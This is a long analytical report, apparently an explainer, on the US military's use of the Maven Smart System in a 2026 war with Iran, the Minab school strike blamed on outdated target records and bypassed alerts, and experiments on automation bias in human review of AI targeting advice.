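Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps had built up its use of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progress from simple simulations to live fire against practice targets. The study is about how soldiers and companies developed the software, and Probasco writes that the details of the system are not her focus. The comparison covers the cell's efficiency and includes no number of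 targets or error rate.

The comparison between 20 soldiers using Maven and 2,000 staff in 2003 doesn't show that Maven makes one person as productive as a hundred. The 2003 staff faced an enemy who was trying to hide, and their mistakes could kill civilians. Satellites and networks also improved over the next two decades, which would have helped the corps with or without AI. The 20 soldiers also depended on people outside the cell, including developers from at least 21 companies. The Decoder reported that an artillery unit did the work of 2,000 staff with 20, but didn't mention that the evidence came from exercises.

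Army leaders also hoped that the platform would let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. In a cell of 20 people who all make decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision. During the war, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI can reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds. Vision of Humanity suggests that he "seemingly confirmed" that the military had reached 1,000 decisions an hour, but his remarks don't support that. Even the opening day's 1,000 targets come to only 42 an hour.

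### Cooper's and Stanley's case, and the doubts

In a video on 11 March, Cooper said that AI tools sift large amounts of data so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He named no particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. A day earlier, Caine had said that Iranian drone attacks were down by 83 per cent since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. If software helped crews reach launchers before they fired, it probably saved lives, which is the best argument for speed. But attacks may also have fallen because Iran was running short of missiles or saving them for later.

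In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims can be true if he meant different tasks, such as finding a record and coordinating a whole set of strikes, and neither means that an officer approves a target in seconds.

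Stanley also argues that people and software make different mistakes and can catch each other's. He told a conference in May that he wanted the "best human-machine team possible", with machines processing data and people judging context and legal intent. This is sensible but depends on people having enough time and information to disagree with the machine. He told Congress that the question was no longer whether the system works. His evidence mostly covered speed and output: the numbers of targets struck and users, and the time that tasks took. Useful evidence on errors would include the share of recommendations that officers rejected and the share of strikes that hit what the folder described.

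Independent analysts mostly worry about how well people will check the system's output. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become a "mere formality". David Leslie, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London, warns that people can feel detached from the consequences of a strike when they leave the thinking to a machine. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, accepts that AI lets the military prepare targets at machine speed but says people must check its output. Carchidi argues that the speed of deployment could overwhelm the military's ability to validate its data. He also repeats Joshi's criticism that the campaign shows operational excellence but has no mechanism connecting the targets to the war's aims.

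CSIS is more favourable, saying that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, partly because it makes labels quick and easy to check. But an object can be correctly labelled and still not be a lawful target.

These analysts also lack figures on the checks, and RUSI says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. The human rights group HRANA recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, but Israel was also bombing Iran, and the total doesn't show which deaths resulted from a wrong detection, an old record or a deliberate decision to accept civilian harm. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, and that record gives little reason to assume that it did in Iran.

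### From headquarters to the whole force

Use of the Maven Smart System was growing quickly before the first strike on Iran. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the latest doubling to the Iran war. But the number had already grown about two and a half times in the eight months before January, so it would probably have kept rising without a war.

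In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a stable place in long-term budgets. The Pentagon had raised the ceiling of its Maven contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion in May 2025. For the 2027 fiscal year it requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and another battle management platform. Tom's Hardware's headline figure of $13 billion for Maven is misleading, because the $13.4 billion in its article is the Pentagon's whole budget for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones.

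A Marine Corps licence that began on 1 October 2026 lets every command in the service, including the reserves, use Maven on any network it is authorised to access. The previous licence covered only certain commands on one secret network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. Marines now also file situation reports through it. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses elsewhere in the Pentagon. Because Maven has these other uses, the number of users is a poor measure of how many people choose targets with it.

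Terrill reports that, according to officials, the system processes about six million pages of text a day. At one minute a page, reading them all would take 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts, so analysts depend on searches and summaries for most of the text. The system's growth requires more computers cleared for secret data, which the Pentagon is short of.

NATO signed a contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025 for its own version of Maven. Britain's defence ministry awarded the company a three-year data analytics contract worth $325 million that December, although the published description doesn't show whether it includes Maven. The United States had earlier given Ukraine a version that provided a clearer picture of the battlefield but left out sensitive information. Maven can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, and one of its language-model tools helps officials apply the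 rules on sharing information with other countries. These features make it easier to work with allies, but an allied officer might receive a detection without the secret intercept that supports it, and would then have less evidence for checking the target.

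## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as lessons were beginning. The missiles hit their intended target rather than missing a nearby base. American planners had chosen the site because their records listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military.

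The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously. They describe small, preventable failures that added up, rather than one disastrous decision.

Counts of the dead vary. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the figures that Minab's prosecutor announced in April, and SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's. Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) give the two higher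 counts, which come from Iranian official sources.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Iranian authorities | 168 | no figure |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, includes the pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The figure of 182 may come from someone mistaking a total of 168 for the number of children and adding 14 teachers. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

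### From naval base to school

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's review of commercial images suggests that builders had finished the walls between them by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Pictures from December 2025 apparently show dozens of people playing in the yard, according to *CNN* (2026) on the Greek site sofokleous10.gr.

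An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who chose targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the walls were built and the playground painted. CNN reported that much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, so it would predate the fence. Both reports can be right if the site's written classification was older than the picture filed with it. The picture may then have shown that the classification was wrong, and the people who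 handled the file either didn't look closely or saw what the label had led them to expect.

### MIDB and MARS

The main target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees it and plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

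SAN describes MARS as AI-powered but also reports that the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both databases, so the new system apparently contains old records too. Automation can transfer a record quickly without confirming that it is still accurate.

At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the main one. A link would have delivered the analyst's note, but someone would still have had to read it and change the entry. Outdated target data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when data on Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson for the Defense Intelligence Agency referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

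### How the site reached the first-day list

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalise targets. Central Command wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority.

The Minab site entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the platform included it in its list of recommended first-day targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists, partly because they had to assess how well each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. The recommendation may have been reasonable given the record, which described the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, the kind of target commanders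 were looking for.

Analysts had updated some records before the war. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that they began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense for hitting the enemy, since a launcher's position can be out of date within an hour, but less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same.

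Target vetting, which exists to catch outdated intelligence, should have covered this. Under current doctrine, commanders can choose whether to request it. This may be because a launcher about to fire leaves no time for a formal review, but that reason doesn't apply to a building that had stood in the same place for years. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

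The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might also have looked at the site. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built them up after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. About 200 people once did this work, SAN reports, citing ProPublica. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts.

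No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

### The overridden alerts and the missing ones

In July, two months before Bloomberg's investigation, CNN reported that Central Command had gone ahead despite alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Three sources said the alerts flagged some intelligence on Iran as years old and in need of another check. According to sofokleous10.gr, adding a site with such outdated intelligence to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two of the sources said that they did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

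Bloomberg's sources said some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, though it is not clear why.

CNN reported that the warnings appeared, while Bloomberg reported that some staff were counting on warnings that apparently never came. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a system other than Maven. The published versions of CNN's report don't name Maven, and CNN's own post about the story places the warnings in "critical databases". A senior officer could have overridden an alert in one of those databases, and the record could then have gone into Maven without it. A staff officer who saw no warning there might have assumed that the intelligence was current. This sequence is a guess, but it would explain both accounts without anyone having lied.

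If the alerts were in Maven itself, the accounts are harder to reconcile. Staff could still have expected more than a notice that a record was old, such as a comparison with recent pictures. The two sets of sources may also have had different interests. Blaming the software takes some pressure off the officers who approved the target, while blaming the commanders takes it off the analysts and the staff.

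Both accounts describe an outdated record, a rush to finish the list and a separate tool that had picked up the changes. They differ mainly on whether anyone in authority knew the record needed checking. CNN's version is worse for the commanders, because in it someone had a specific reason to check the intelligence and chose not to.

### Palantir's reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the data in Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides.

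The contract may well settle who is liable, but it doesn't help a staff officer who believes the software has already checked the dates. Palantir employs several former senior officers. Some of them work in Central Command's headquarters, where they hold high-level clearances and keep the software running. If they knew about the misunderstanding, they were in a good position to correct it, but no public account shows whether they knew.

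After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence, look for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes don't prove that Maven malfunctioned in February, but they do suggest that an automated check was feasible, since Palantir had one working within about seven months. There are no public figures on how many bad records the new functions miss or how often they flag good ones.

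### Which checks could have caught the error

The 2019 note was the earliest opportunity to prevent the strike. The analyst had already spotted the changes, so a working link to the MIDB would probably have prevented it if somebody had acted on the note.

The age alerts may have been less useful than they sound. An alert based on a record's date doesn't show whether a building is a disused barracks or a school, and if hundreds of the opening targets carried one, it would not have made Minab stand out. A senior officer who approves hundreds of such records at once adds little protection. The alerts would have helped if each had required an analyst to check a new image before anyone could approve the target.

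Vetting would probably have caught the error if it included a recent satellite image, because the playground was visible from space. It could have missed the error if analysts only compared the entry with other records that repeated the same classification.

The lawyer was less likely to notice, because lawyers mostly work from the target folder, and one who reads that a building is a naval facility has little reason to object. Published accounts don't indicate whether anyone had put the school on the no-strike list.

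A full civilian-harm team would have had a better chance of noticing the school, since finding schools near targets is part of its work. Reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take ten people a little over six working days, but one person more than twelve weeks. Bloomberg nevertheless says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. If the team had started from the same outdated classification of the site, it might have spent its time on the neighbouring houses instead.

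The launch crew could hardly have caught the error, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have chosen in advance and the crew does not see the building. Attacking at night, when the school would have been empty, could have limited the harm regardless of any error in the record. But planners presumably chose the hour of the opening attack for reasons unrelated to one building in Minab.

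Extra checks help less when they all depend on the same record. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and each of four checks catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If the checks fail independently, an average of about 0.03 wrong records get through (20 × 0.2⁴). If all four reviewers read the same folder and miss the same errors, an average of four get through (20 × 0.2). The kill chain before the Iran war seems to have been closer to the second case. Other records among the opening targets may also have been wrong but drawn no attention because nobody died.

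Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The shortage helps explain the failure, but it doesn't excuse the commanders, who could have struck fewer targets on the first day or left the least certain ones for later. Maven saved hours of work on the list, and staff could have used that time to look at new pictures.

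### What is not known about the part AI played

AI almost certainly did not create the error. The compound's classification was more than ten years old, and Project Maven began in 2017. This kind of mistake also happens without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because American databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

It is not publicly known what Maven did with the Minab record. "Recommended" could mean that an algorithm ranked the site above others, or that an officer had selected Revolutionary Guard naval facilities and the software listed them. No account includes a score or a rank for the site. It is also unknown whether an image model processed recent pictures of the compound. Even if one did, it would not have identified a school if it could only label objects such as vehicles and buildings.

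The role of Claude, the language model then built into Maven, is just as unclear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence shows that it read, summarised or ranked the Minab record.

The finding of "overreliance" on AI is also vague. Bloomberg's sources didn't say how many staff expected Maven to flag old data, or whether any of them had handled the Minab file. If any of them had, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because they would have been trusting the absence of a warning rather than a recommendation they could see and disagree with. People may not notice when a check they take for granted hasn't happened.

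Maven's speed may have mattered more than any single output. When staff spend hours on a target list, someone has a chance to open the folder and notice a football pitch. But the administration also wanted a very large attack quickly, and officers under that pressure could have rushed an old record through without Maven. The public evidence supports the claim that misplaced trust in AI contributed to the error, but it is not strong enough to show that the strike would have been avoided without AI.

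### The UN finding and the unpublished report

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had found that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) presented this as the Pentagon accepting responsibility, but the government had not done so publicly.

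President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", as Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* reported, and in July he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The official position remains that the incident is under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians.

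In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding also covers a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd on the same day as the school strike. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

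The words "beyond negligence" matter because an honest mistake, even a careless one, is generally not a war crime. If CNN is right that an officer approved the target despite an alert, it would be harder to call the strike merely careless. The officer's lawyer could answer that the alert concerned the age of a record and did not indicate that there was a school. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

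The Pentagon had still not published its own findings by 27 November, ABC Color reported. Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until Congress received the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon personnel that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

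The House version of the annual defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may not help much while the Pentagon says it is still investigating. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. Adam Smith, the Democrat who expects to chair the committee next year, has promised oversight of the war, according to The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). His committee could ask for the log showing who approved the Minab entry, what alerts it carried and what Maven displayed.

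## The West Point experiment on trust in machine advice

Before the strike on Minab, some people at Central Command reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated records. That would be automation bias, which includes both missing a problem because a machine didn't flag it (an error of omission) and following a machine's bad advice (an error of commission). The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

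Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested how prone future American officers are to these mistakes. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, invited 529 cadets by email to take a survey. 236 cadets completed it for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

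### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten scored rounds that followed, parts of the aircraft were hidden and participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The last five rounds were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

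In each scored round, the participant gave a first answer and then usually saw advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described this adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. After seeing it, the participant could keep or change the first answer. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

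The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are higher because they count only the trials in which the advice was wrong. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all trials with AI advice, roughly half of which had correct advice. Twenty errors in about 258 trials with wrong advice is 7.8 per cent, and 143 in about 796 is 18 per cent, so changing the denominator accounts for nearly all of the increase. The rest comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. In that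 model, being a cadet multiplies the odds of following wrong advice by e<sup>−0.937</sup>, or about 0.39.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap. The difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

### What the rejection rate hides

The 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice as much as anyone. They too are shares of all the trials, so if half the advice was right, both groups "rejected" about nine in ten pieces of right advice. That is implausibly high, probably because of how the study counted rejections. If a participant answered "enemy", received the advice "enemy" and kept the answer, this was apparently counted as a rejection because the participant had not switched. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge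 that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

Right advice could correct only people who had started out wrong, and wrong advice could mislead only people who had started out right. A rough correction for this assumes that first answers in the easier scored rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent.

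| Rough estimate | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to be misled | 200 | 410 |
| Misled by wrong advice | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| Chances to be corrected | 60 | 380 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 30 (50%) | 300 (80%) |

On these numbers the cadets did better on both counts, and the difference was large even though the rejection rates were nearly equal. But the estimate for rejected advice depends heavily on how accurate the cadets' first answers were. If time pressure cut that accuracy to 70 per cent, they would have kept about 62 per cent of their wrong answers instead of half. The trial-by-trial data would settle this because they include each first answer.

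### How far the result reaches

The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system said to have been extensively tested, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill.

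The participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven usually sees the software's yellow box first and decides whether to confirm it, which makes it harder to form a separate opinion. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, far more often than would be acceptable for software in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If this also holds for targeting, reviewers may be more likely to miss an error when the system is right 99 times in 100 than when its accuracy varies.

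A participant could look again at the wing tips, but an officer who reads that a building is a naval facility cannot check this by rereading the entry. The harder rounds, in which a hidden feature could make checking impossible, are closer to the officer's situation. The main analysis reasonably excludes them, because following advice that nobody can check is not clearly a mistake.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because it gave participants no alerts to miss. This is a serious gap for targeting. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which software determines which options reach the commander. A commander who sees one highlighted building may reject it, but can hardly ask about a second building that the software left out.

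### Experiments on other people

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), a larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets, so the larger study provides little evidence about real experts.

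More senior officers seem cautious in what they say about AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated their trust in a hypothetical military AI in nine scenarios, which varied its purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and six other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) had reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines. These are opinions about hypothetical systems, and an officer who distrusts AI in a questionnaire may still accept its recommendation when tired.

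In another experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian cadets control a simulated remote gun in August and September 2024. Each cadet watched 12 film clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and chose whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to their choices.

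The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be inaccurate, which may be why they ignored them. With only 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. By ignoring correct labels, the cadets missed help they needed, because they often chose wrongly on their own. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper clips of one scene the cadets chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera. They would therefore have shot most of the people with cameras in those clips, and correct labels did not measurably help.

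The largest recent experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, appears to describe the same experiment in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. In that account, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

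A preference for human sources does not show that the participants checked the software well. In a hypothetical case, they might approve 90 of 100 strikes recommended by an analyst and 80 of 100 recommended by the software. That would count as aversion to the software, but they would still have approved most of its recommendations, perhaps including most of its mistakes.

Taken together, these experiments are fair evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. They are much weaker evidence about headquarters where commanders set the pace or, as Abraham's sources reported from Gaza, tell officers to rely on the software's list. (Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that reviewers there had only seconds for each decision.)

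### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Air defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades, and it has gone wrong in different ways in the US Army and Navy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) covers air defence incidents from both services in one of its three case studies. The other two cover Tesla's Autopilot and accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

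During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews trusted it too much, partly because they followed their training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly argue that if senior officers write procedures directing people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers and not with the operator's psychology.

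On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The crew seem to have misread the data under stress rather than considered and rejected it. The case is therefore a better example of human error, made easy by the display, than of distrust in a machine.

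### What counts as human review

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the idea that targeting software needs little regulation because it only assists people. They point to the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting, errors in the systems, and biases in human judgement. Each is a concern on its own, but together they could lead to breaches of the duty to take precautions in attack.

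If they are right, a person's approval is not enough to satisfy that duty, and the reviewer must be able to verify the target. To do that, the reviewer must see the evidence behind a recommendation, know how old it is, have time to question it, and be free to reject it. Lushenko quotes a similar list from the scholar Elke Schwarz, who adds that the system should be predictable and properly tested and its operators trained. There is still no agreed legal test. Lushenko notes that the two phrases in common use, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement", have little international consensus behind them and are hard to measure. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that excessive trust erodes a user's ability to operate a system responsibly, even when the user formally remains in charge.

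Supporters of the software reply that review by people alone also fails. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarises the supporters' case as a promise of more accurate operations and better compliance with the law of war. The experiments give this reply some support. With no time limit, the West Point cadets still misidentified nearly one practice aircraft in four, and the Australians apparently shot most of the people with cameras. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul were also failures of human review. A fair test would therefore compare people using software with people working without it, on the same targets and under the same pressure.

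This reply does not justify a review in which the person contributes nothing. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are sound. An officer who approves everything leaves precision at 90 per cent. An officer who rejects 100 at random will on average remove 90 sound targets and 10 bad ones, which also leaves precision at 90 per cent. An officer who rejects 80 bad targets and 20 sound ones raises it to 880 / 900, or about 98 per cent. The second and third officers reject the same number, so to show that its review works, an army would have to show that its officers reject the right targets, not just publish how many they reject.

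Shereshevsky raises a problem that even perfect review would not solve. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. He and Yuval Shany argue that fast target production removes this practical limit and so allows far more destruction without breaking the law. One remedy they consider is to presume that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky recognises that such a rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter war would cause much less destruction without the software.

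### Training, time, evidence and planted errors

The West Point study did not test training, although training is the remedy most often drawn from it, including in the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The study compared cadets with other people, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training explains the difference. In their statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may have tried harder, and they had been exposed to chatbots for two and a half years, whereas the public answered in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy could test the effect of training by randomly assigning half of a class to take an AI course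 before the experiment and the other half to take it afterwards.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving a rushed reviewer more time. The West Point rounds changed the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible at the same time. More time should help when the reviewer has something to check, such as a recent photograph, and much less when the reviewer only rereads the same record.

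There is better evidence for changing what reviewers see, but it is mixed. In the Israeli experiment, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike helps only if the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

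Independent evidence seems the most promising remedy for a case like Minab, because it gives the reviewer a source that does not contain the record's mistake. The reviewer could also study a new image and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the software's classification. Every participant in the West Point experiment worked in this order, so the experiment cannot show how much the order helps. A trial could easily compare this order with the usual one.

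A targeting staff could test whether review works in daily use by planting errors. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If the staff added 50 false entries to a list of 1,000 genuine proposals and reviewers caught 40, their catch rate would be about 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If they also found 12 errors among the genuine proposals, those proposals probably contained about 12 / 0.8 = 15 errors, and about three got through.

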